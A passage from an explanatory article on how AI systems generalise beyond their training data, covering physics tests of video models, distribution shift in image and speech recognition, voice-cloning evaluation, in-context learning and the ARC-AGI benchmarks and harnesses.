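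Li and colleagues also trained two models on the lamp videos alone. These predicted ordinary test cases with about half Wan's error. But their timing went beyond the trained lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan's did in all 36. When shown three hanging objects, they merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had always been in training. Wan and the other five kept all the objects. The earlier training on varied video evidently helped, but nobody outside the companies knows how many swinging objects it contained. The distance beyond the training range was also modest. A pendulum of 1.76 metres is about 17% longer than the longest in the lamp videos, and Sethi and colleagues' models could draw circles 20% larger than any they had seen.

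A model can also generate wrong motion even when it has learned the relevant law. When Li and colleagues gave Tencent's HunyuanVideo-1.5 a single frame of a lamp held at 60°, the lamp stayed frozen in the air. When they gave it two seconds of a real swing ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly. The single frame showed the lamp's position but not its speed, and the model apparently could not infer that a lamp at rest there should start to fall. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) likewise reports that the internal activity of video diffusion models indicates whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the videos they generate break the same laws.

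### Physics tests of current video models

Other tests from 2026 cover more kinds of physics. For *ACWM-Phys* (2026), Xue, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model from scratch on each of eight simulated tasks, in which the model predicts the video that follows from a series of actions. They then changed something in the scene, such as the number of objects or the size of a cloth. The table gives the error in the moving parts of the picture for four of the tasks:

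| Task | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Moving a two-part arm | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Moving a seven-joint robot arm | 13.5 | 53.8 |
| Pushing a cloth over a ball | 63.7 | 93.7 |

The fall in error for the cubes shows that a changed scene can also be easier, so the difference between the two columns doesn't reflect novelty alone. Still, the robot arm's error quadrupled. Xue and colleagues conclude that their models cope with changes when the motion is simple and geometric, but rely on familiar appearances when it is complicated. For example, when the amount of water was unfamiliar, part of it sometimes vanished.

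*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) instead tests eight finished video models. The researchers gave each model a starting picture and a description for each of 40 experiments, then measured whether the resulting videos followed the relevant law. A ball thrown at 45°, for example, should reach a maximum height of a quarter of the distance it travels, whatever its speed. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100, and the weakest scored 18.8. Correct animations made by the researchers averaged 97.5 on the physical measurements, so the measuring method does not explain the low scores.

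The results varied greatly between experiments. All eight models scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels. On light reflecting from a surface, two scored about 96 and the other six scored below 50. The average for free fall was only 26.6, although every video was coherent enough to be measured. Large video collections surely contain many falling objects, so the models probably do not struggle with free fall because it requires extrapolation. The objects in their videos appear to fall, but the distance fallen does not grow with the square of the time as it should.

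*Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models also have difficulty with composition over time. They did worse when one physical law had to take over from another, as when a falling object hits something and passes on its momentum. The model has to carry position and speed correctly from one stage to the next. The models also did worse in real scenes than in simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

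### Does broad training data solve the problem?

One reply to these results is that commercial systems rarely need to extrapolate because their training data cover nearly everything users ask for. Bradley points out, for example, that the training set may well contain a picture of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks, even if that combination looks new. Developers can also fill gaps when they find them, as the Qwen team does by adding examples of whatever its image generator gets wrong. The Visual Generative Lab supports part of this reply, since its models were reliable on most values and many combinations within the range of their training data.

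Developers seldom disclose their training data in detail, so outsiders can't check how much the data cover, but they can test whether finished models handle simple requests. Sethi and colleagues asked eight text-to-image models for red circles or an arrow on a white background. The best, FLUX.2 klein, got 89% of positions, 74% of directions and 58% of numbers right. No model did better than chance on size. When the requested width of a circle increased by ten percent of the picture's width, the width of the drawn circle increased by less than one percent of the picture's width. All eight models have publicly available weights. Leading commercial systems such as GPT Image 2.5, which were not tested, may do better.

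These models have surely seen circles of every size. A likely explanation for the failure is that captions hardly ever state how much of the picture an object fills, so the training data rarely link pictures to requests for a particular size. The experiment with sentences about the radius suggests that this gap is serious. If a model that receives sizes as text cannot fill in the values between those it has seen, developers would need captions for almost every size, not just the largest and smallest.

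Free fall is a different problem, because the data already contain many videos of falling objects. No dataset can include most combinations when there are many properties. Ten properties with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations, and training on three quarters of them, as Sethi and colleagues did in their most successful tests, is impossible. If seeing each value in about six different combinations is enough, as it was for shapes and colours, the data needed would grow with the number of values rather than the number of combinations. But the figure of six comes from twelve tests with only two properties, which were easy to separate.

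## Do speech and image systems still work with new speakers, recordings and photographs?

Ecologists use cameras that photograph any passing animal, and classifiers that name the species. When they move a camera to another forest, the task stays the same, but the angle, lighting, background and mix of species change. Sara Beery, who helped build WILDS, a collection of tests for such changes, reported in a 2024 lecture at MIT that performance fell by about 16% at camera sites that were not in the training data. Speech recognisers face similar changes with every new speaker and microphone. These changes do not require an unfamiliar kind of output, as a request for an unusually large circle does.

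### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a change of source can hurt a classifier that answers yes or no. If S is the old source, T is the new one and h is the rule the classifier has learned, then

error in T of h ≤ error in S of h + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

Held-out data from the old source measure the error in S. Any two rules the classifier could have learned disagree at some rate in S and at some rate in T. Half the distance d(S, T) is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of rules. If two rules disagree on 1% of the old images but 31% of the new ones, half the distance is at least 0.3. Two such rules perform almost equally well on the old data, so a learner could easily pick the one that fails on the new data.

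The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in S and T that any single available rule can achieve.

On new data, h can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where the two rules disagree. They disagree on the new data at most ½ · d(S, T) more often than on the old data, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The error rate of h on new data is therefore at most its error rate on the old data, plus the best joint rule's error rates on both, plus ½ · d(S, T).

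Researchers can estimate the distance without labels, because they can check whether two rules disagree without knowing the right answer. In practice, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the better it does, the larger the distance. But λ includes errors in the new setting, which nobody can count without knowing the right answers there. Suppose a spam filter learned from people who consider newsletters spam, and its next user wants to read them. If they all receive the same mix of emails, 20% of them newsletters, the distance is zero. Yet any rule must be wrong about each newsletter for one side or the other, so λ is at least 20%. Assuming that λ is small is reasonable for photographs of horses, but less safe for a classifier that marks essays as good or bad, because new readers may have different standards.

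The bound can also be too loose to be useful. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a test of ten networks that turn microscope images of tissue into numerical descriptions. The descriptions from nine of them revealed which hospital an image came from with 93% to 99% accuracy. If a classifier of the kind the bound covers could tell two hospitals apart with 97% accuracy, half the distance would be at least 0.94, and the bound would allow almost any error.

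Reducing the distance can still help. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) trained such networks further with a loss that penalises differences between distributions. This improved results at new hospitals, even without any data from them. But a small distance isn't enough. A network that gave every image the same description would reduce the distance to zero but make λ large, since no rule could then tell healthy tissue from a tumour.

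### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new test photographs while trying to change the source as little as possible. They used Flickr, the website that supplied the originals, chose pictures from a similar period, and gave paid labellers the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, much more than the sampling error of about one point for a test set of this size. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early network, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

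Researchers had been tuning their models on the old test photographs for almost ten years, so overfitting was an obvious suspect. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came at the end of all this tuning. Instead, the ranking barely changed and the better models tended to lose slightly less:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate photographs, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracy.

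*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar relationships in many other cases, such as satellite images from later years. For 219 ImageNet models, a straight line predicted accuracy on the new photographs with an R² of 0.996, after a rescaling that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On CIFAR-10, even simple methods that compare an image with its nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved a model along the line but not above it.

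Tissue images were an exception. Models that were right 95% of the time on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% at a new hospital. The models had evidently learned rules that agreed on the old images but not on the new ones, which is the situation Ben-David and colleagues' distance describes. Testing on held-out images from the old hospitals could not have shown which models would fail.

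### Was CLIP robust, or had it seen sketches?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was much more accurate on new images than its accuracy on the original ImageNet test would predict. It was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, and it can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each category. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the re-collected photographs, but CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP models also did much better than most ImageNet models on sketches and paintings.

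Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the number of images, where the images came from, the captions used in training, the texts used for classification, and the loss. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with category labels. Both stayed close to the ImageNet line. Only a different source of images produced large gains, so captions helped mainly by letting OpenAI use web images that nobody had sorted into categories.

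CLIP may recognise sketches well because varied photographs taught it more general rules, or because its training images from the web included sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) took about 201 million images, removed the 8.3 million that resembled the test sketches more closely than any ImageNet training photograph did, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%. Near-copies of the test images therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage. However, the training set could still contain sketches of other subjects, so CLIP may not have learned to recognise sketches from photographs alone.

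The next experiment removed the whole style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate photographs from *renditions*, meaning sketches, paintings and similar images. They used it to build training sets of 57 million images each and to clean up the tests:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
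|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half its accuracy on them. The relative loss was about the same whether the training set had 4 million photographs or 57 million.

The two experiments are compatible if CLIP can combine what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of cats. This would be composition, which image generators also handled better than values outside their training range. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

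### Where image models stand now

Recent networks have much smaller gaps. *DINOv3* (2025) compared several by training a simple classifier on top of each, using only ImageNet photographs. DINOv3, like its predecessor DINOv2, learned from images without captions or labels, while SigLIP 2, like CLIP, learned from images and text.

| Network | Original test | Re-collected test | Renditions | Sketches |
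|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 65.4% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.8% |

The networks had already learned from far broader collections than ImageNet, so these results don't show that generalising from photographs to sketches is a solved problem. A gap of 7 to 8 points remains even on the re-collected photographs.

Wrong labels make such gaps harder to interpret. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 original test photographs and found that about 12% of the labels were incorrect. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a specialised classifier, stayed at about 91%. On single-object photographs that had been mislabelled, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. This is probably because classifiers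 trained on ImageNet learn the patterns in its labels, including the mistakes. Learning those patterns raises their scores on the original test but would help less on photographs that other people labelled.

Volkov and colleagues also estimated that at least 436 of the 10,000 re-collected photographs have wrong labels. They looked at photographs on which GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2 agreed, and assumed that the two models are equally reliable on both test sets. If the new photographs are harder, as Recht and colleagues concluded, the models may agree on more wrong answers, which would make the estimate too high.

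The newest general models still lose accuracy on some unfamiliar images. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws and folded shapes. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the benchmark's in-distribution puzzles and 80.6% on its out-of-distribution ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. Neither model was trained on examples from the benchmark for this test, so part of the drop may be because the out-of-distribution puzzles are harder.

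Medical images also remain difficult. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes a comparison of 20 tissue-image networks in which robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no network was fully robust to a change of hospital. Networks with more training data tended to score higher. *HERO* (2026) found the same trend among six public networks, but its own network was more robust than the size of its training set predicted. A short extra stage of training raised that network's score from 0.881 to 0.892. The HERO team suspects that the mix of scanners, tissue stains and hospitals in the training data also matters.

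### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, OpenAI's Whisper played much the same role as CLIP. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web that already had transcripts, and released it in 2022. Its developers compared it with a version of the wav2vec 2.0 network trained to transcribe LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. They measured the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

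| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Volunteers reading sentences aloud | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Interviews with speakers of African American English | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Phone calls between friends and relatives | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Dinner parties, recorded from across the room | 65.8% | 25.5% |

Testing only on LibriSpeech's clean audiobook recordings would not have revealed Whisper's advantage over other models. Across 13 other test sets, its average word error rate was 12.8%, compared with 29.3% for wav2vec 2.0. Many models trained on audiobooks beat Whisper on LibriSpeech in quiet conditions, but Whisper did better once its developers added loud pub noise.

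OpenAI did not train Whisper on any of these collections, but the web audio it used surely included accents, phone calls and noisy rooms. OpenAI did not release that audio, so outsiders can't run an experiment like the one with sketches, for example by removing every phone call from the training data.

Whisper's results suggest that accuracy in a language depends heavily on how much training audio there is in that language. Its error rate roughly halved for every 16-fold increase in hours of audio. Whisper did worse than this trend predicts on some languages with their own scripts and few close relatives in the data, such as Hebrew and Telugu. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, recognises more than 1,600 languages. Meta reported that it got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. Among languages with at least ten hours of training audio, 95% met that standard, compared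 with 36% of those with less.

The effect of accent is harder to measure because recordings of different groups often differ in other ways. The interviews in the table, for example, are conversations, which are harder to transcribe than audiobooks whatever the dialect. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues addressed this by comparing matched interview recordings of Black and white Americans. Five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said the same short phrases, so the main cause was probably unfamiliar pronunciation rather than vocabulary. Those systems are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

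Whisper also sometimes invents whole phrases or sentences, an error that is easy to miss. In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues found that it did this in about 1% of recordings, and more often when the speaker had aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses.

### Copying a voice from a few seconds of audio

Voice-cloning systems also have to generalise to new speakers, but they produce a speaker's voice rather than recognise what the speaker says. Microsoft trained VALL-E (2023) on 60,000 hours of speech by about 7,000 people, and it could imitate other people from three-second recordings. Among thousands of training voices, several usually resemble a new one in pitch, timbre and accent, so much of the task may be interpolation between them.

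Researchers usually evaluate cloned speech with two other networks. A speech recogniser transcribes it, and the error rate indicates how intelligible the speech is. A network trained to identify speakers converts the clone and the reference recording into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists, which is at most 1, indicates how closely the voices match.

In its developers' English tests in late 2024, CosyVoice2 had a word error rate of 2.6% and a speaker similarity of 0.65, compared with 2.1% and 0.73 for real recordings of the same speakers. ByteDance's Seed-TTS had a similarity of 0.76, higher than the real recordings. A person's voice changes between recordings, but a clone can score higher by copying the mood and microphone of the reference recording, so Seed-TTS's score doesn't show that its clones sounded more like the speakers than real recordings did. Some image generators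 similarly scored better than real photographs on the Fréchet distance.

Quality varied more between languages. CosyVoice2's character error rate was about 19% in Japanese but 8% in Korean, although its training data contained roughly twice as much Japanese as Korean. Its developers said the system sometimes pronounced Japanese characters as Chinese, because the two languages share many characters and most of the training data was Chinese. More Chinese data would not fix this and might make it worse.

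The two scores also miss much of what listeners care about. A flat reading can be intelligible and sound like the right person. In the *MultiVox* ratings, for example, CosyVoice scored far below professional actors when voices had to convey cues such as emotion. The scores are also less reliable for unusual voices and rare languages. If a recogniser makes many errors on real speech by someone with a speech disorder, its errors on a clone of that voice are weak evidence of the clone's quality.

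### Does broad data make a model robust, or only make fewer inputs new?

In their 2024 experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to training sets with different numbers of photographs. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over to the new style. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs. A developer who knows which new setting to expect will therefore probably gain more from collecting a few examples of it than from collecting more of the existing kind of data.

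Beery objects to relying on this because developers cannot anticipate every change, and the world keeps changing after they have collected their data. Her example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose makers collected many pictures of dog mess so that the robot would stop driving through it. One owner replied that he wished they had also collected pictures of rugs, because his robot mistook black stripes for cliffs and would not cross them.

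She also warns that the usual way of testing hides such failures. If developers split their photographs into training and test sets at random, pictures from the same camera end up in both. Testing on camera sites, hospitals or speakers that were left out of training entirely gives a more realistic estimate of how a system will perform on new ones.

Some inputs seem ordinary to people but differ from a network's training data. Beery describes a 3D-printed turtle whose specially designed surface pattern led image classifiers to label it a rifle with high confidence from many angles. Noise can also be designed to make a speech recogniser produce a completely different sentence, although the recording sounds almost unchanged to a listener. Even a very large collection of ordinary photographs and recordings is very unlikely to contain such patterns.

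## Can a language model learn a new task from a few examples?

A language model given the text "cold → hot, tall → short, early →" will usually continue with "late". Only the two finished pairs, called *demonstrations*, show that the task is to give opposites. Learning a task from demonstrations in the prompt is called *in-context learning*, and it leaves the network's parameters unchanged. The demonstrations affect only the calculations the network makes while processing that prompt, so they have no effect on the next one.

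The ability of language models to learn a task from a few examples became widely known in 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3. The model added two-digit numbers correctly 77% of the time without examples and every time with examples in the prompt. But it got only 80% of three-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums right, so it had not learned a rule of addition that works for numbers of any length.

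### Recognising a task or learning one

On one account, the demonstrations only help the model find a task it already learned in training. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues described this in 2021 as a form of Bayesian inference:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt)

On one account, the model's prediction is a sum over the tasks in its training data, and each demonstration makes some of those tasks more probable and others less so. On the other account, the model has learned a general procedure for fitting rules to examples, and can apply it to a rule that was never in its training data.

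The two accounts give different predictions in a simple case. Suppose every training prompt listed points on a line through the origin, with a slope of either 1 or 3 and random errors with a standard deviation of 1. A new prompt gives the points (1, 2.5) and (2, 5), and the network has to predict the value at 4. These points are about 150 times as likely with slope 3 as with slope 1, so a network that only recognises tasks from training would predict almost 12, while a network that fits a line to the points would predict 10.

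Allan Raventós and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2023, with eight slopes per task instead of one. They trained transformers on different numbers of tasks and tested them on new tasks. With few training tasks, the networks behaved like the recogniser. Above a threshold of very roughly 16,000 tasks, they came close to the best general method of fitting a line, even though recognising the training tasks would have given a lower training loss. Diffusion models similarly shift from copying their examples to producing new pictures as the training set grows. The recogniser's answer is the same kind of weighted average as the copying denoiser's.

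Experiments on models trained on ordinary text suggest that examples can both point a model to a task it already knows and teach it a different rule. Sewon Min and colleagues gave 12 models examples of tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, but with randomly assigned labels. Accuracy fell by only about 0 to 5 percentage points. The models evidently used the examples to identify the topic, the possible labels and the format, and took the rule from their training. Jerry Wei and colleagues later reversed all the labels, so that positive sentences were labelled "negative". Small models kept giving the usual labels, but the largest ones mostly followed the reversed rule, which they could only have learned from the prompt. However, reversing a familiar rule is much easier than discovering an unfamiliar one.

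### A grid puzzle, step by step

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, tests whether a system can discover unfamiliar rules. François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Each task has a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, with digits for colours and 0 for the background:

```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test

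2 2 0 0     4 4 0 0     1 0 0 0     0 0 0 0     0 5 0 0     ? ? ? ?
2 0 0 0  →  4 0 0 0     0 0 3 3  →  0 0 1 1     0 5 0 7  →  ? ? ? ?
0 0 0 4     0 0 0 0     0 0 3 3     0 0 1 1     0 5 0 0     ? ? ? ?
```

In the first demonstration, the shape made of 2s turns into 4s and the single 4 disappears. Several rules fit:

- Every 2 becomes a 4, and every 4 becomes background.
- The shape on the left takes the colour of the one on the right, which disappears.
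- The larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, which disappears.

The second demonstration contains no 2s or 4s, yet its colours change, so the first rule is wrong. The second rule would turn the single 1 on the left into a 3 and delete the square, which is not what happened. The third rule works for both pairs. In the test grid, the bar of 5s is the larger shape, so it becomes a bar of 7s and the single 7 disappears:

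```
0 7 0 0
0 7 0 0
0 7 0 0
```

A language model can reason through the candidates in text like this, or it can write each one as a short program, run it on the demonstrations and discard it if any cell is wrong. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) points out that a program can reproduce every demonstration and still fail on the test grid.

Another method, *test-time training*, does change the parameters. The system holds out one demonstration and trains the network to predict its output from the others. Rotating the grids and swapping their colours produces many more exercises. The network still has to learn the new rule from the same few demonstrations, although this isn't in-context learning in the strict sense.

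ARC-AGI tasks have checkable answers, so the benchmark measures how well a system infers a rule from examples, not how well it judges a picture or an essay.

### From 0% to 91% on static puzzles

Training larger language models on more text had improved them at almost everything else, but it helped little on ARC-AGI-1, the first version. Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024), noted that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The winner of a 2020 contest reached about 20% with a simple program search that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Test-time training reached 53.5% in 2024.

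In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% when given 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, but the test puzzles were private.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the next version, reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle from the first set and 300 seconds for one from the second. Entrants in the yearly contest have up to 12 hours on four modest graphics processors, without internet access, to solve 240 hidden puzzles. They may submit two answers for each test grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in 2025 scored 24.03% on the private puzzles, at about $0.20 per puzzle.

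A year later the top score was 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize in the results of December 4, 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, competed for the Vienna-based Fields Model Initiative. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, describes a system built on open-source AI that ran without internet access. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time.

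Nguyen and Trinh's experiments under the same limits suggest what drives such gains. They tested their systems on the 120 semi-private puzzles, which the Foundation keeps hidden but uses to test outside models. An open reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 42.4% on these with no time limit and no adaptation to the contest. With the time limit, their system based on it improved from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because it used the time better, for example by starting a long first attempt at every puzzle before any second attempts. They also had the model write a program after each answer and check that program on the demonstrations. A larger model from the same family reached 56.67%. So part of the rise since 2025 probably comes from better general models and part from better ways of running them.

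### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys and an undo button, and click on any cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones. There are no demonstrations, so the player has to produce its own examples by acting and watching what changes.

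The scoring rewards players for learning quickly. If h is the number of actions a typical successful person needs for a level and a is the number the AI system uses, the level score is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%. Even at human speed it would score only 40%.

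At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. A typical person would still score far less than 100%, because each level is scored against only the people who finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that human testers average 48% on the public games.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at the launch, with 0.50%. The Foundation then studied 160 attempts by two slightly newer models that also scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often identified what a single action did but failed to work out how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to aim the container before pouring. The models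 also misidentified new games as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves applying those games' rules instead of learning the new ones.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. With a different setup, Astra scored 99.9%.

### Why the setup matters so much

To play a game, a language model needs a program, called a *harness*, to send it each new grid and carry out the action it chooses. In the Foundation's standard harness, only the model's visible reply carries over to the next turn. OpenAI found that this discarded the private reasoning its models do before replying, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every action. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, or about 40 grids at one character per cell.

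OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and, when the conversation grew too long, summarised the earlier part. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The Foundation now reports results both with its standard harness and with each provider's own way of managing the conversation:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
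|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The detailed results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* support the view that memory accounts for most of the difference. With its own context management, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, even with private reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and it scored higher with private reasoning off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%). This is likely because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

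Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A custom harness can contain part of the solution. Researchers at Duke designed one around a few of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

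Retained reasoning contains no such hints, since it consists only of what the model worked out while playing. The higher scores are therefore more informative about whether a model can learn a new task within one conversation. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly. The standard harness tests the narrower question of whether the model can write itself good enough notes.

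### Did the models learn to learn, or learn the format?

Part of the evidence for general learning is how few actions Astra needed. At maximum effort and with its own context management, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that tried moves blindly would need far more.

In its notes, Astra also wrote down the rules it had inferred for each game, using a compact notation of its own. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" described a planned sequence of changes to two mechanisms. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then others to handle combat and predict the movements of guards, and it compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This is much closer to working out the rules of an unfamiliar game than to mistaking it for Breakout.

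The opposing argument is that developers have trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the test puzzles are no longer very new to them. The Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles, a hidden test puzzle could usually be similar to one of them. As evidence, the Foundation cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is ARC's own colour scheme, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

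For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the 25 public ones. It also tested whether its games were different enough from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. But this check can't cover practice games that a company has generated for itself.

Claude Opus 5 is the most closely examined case, since Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two models it had clearly beaten or was expected to beat on ARC-AGI-3. It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated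 the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same genre.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result may be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower overall score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by a smaller amount. This is good evidence that the gain was uneven, but one unusual game is not enough to show how far the gain extends.

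Small specialised systems can solve many ARC puzzles by learning the format alone. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one processor. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, roughly what o3 scored on the private ones, but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. A high score on the first version therefore doesn't require broad knowledge or general reasoning. The second version uses the same colours and grid sizes, so the lower score suggests that familiarity with the format helps less when the rules have more steps.

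A neural network may not be necessary for some of this. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver without one, which searches for short programs that explain the demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time per puzzle.

Training on artificial puzzles doesn't automatically help either. Nguyen and Trinh wrote 12,000 rules as programs, each behaving differently from the rest, and generated 95,993 puzzles from them. They discarded any puzzle that one of 12 crude shortcuts could solve, such as copying a demonstration's output. Further training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised a small puzzle-solving model's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. A version trained on the real puzzles and all the artificial ones scored 28.61%, and no version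 trained with artificial puzzles beat the one trained on real puzzles alone.

The artificial puzzles may have been the wrong kind. The output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The model had already learned from millions of other synthetic examples, so the result doesn't refute the Foundation's suspicion about much larger efforts. But it shows that having many different rules is not enough if they come from the wrong distribution.

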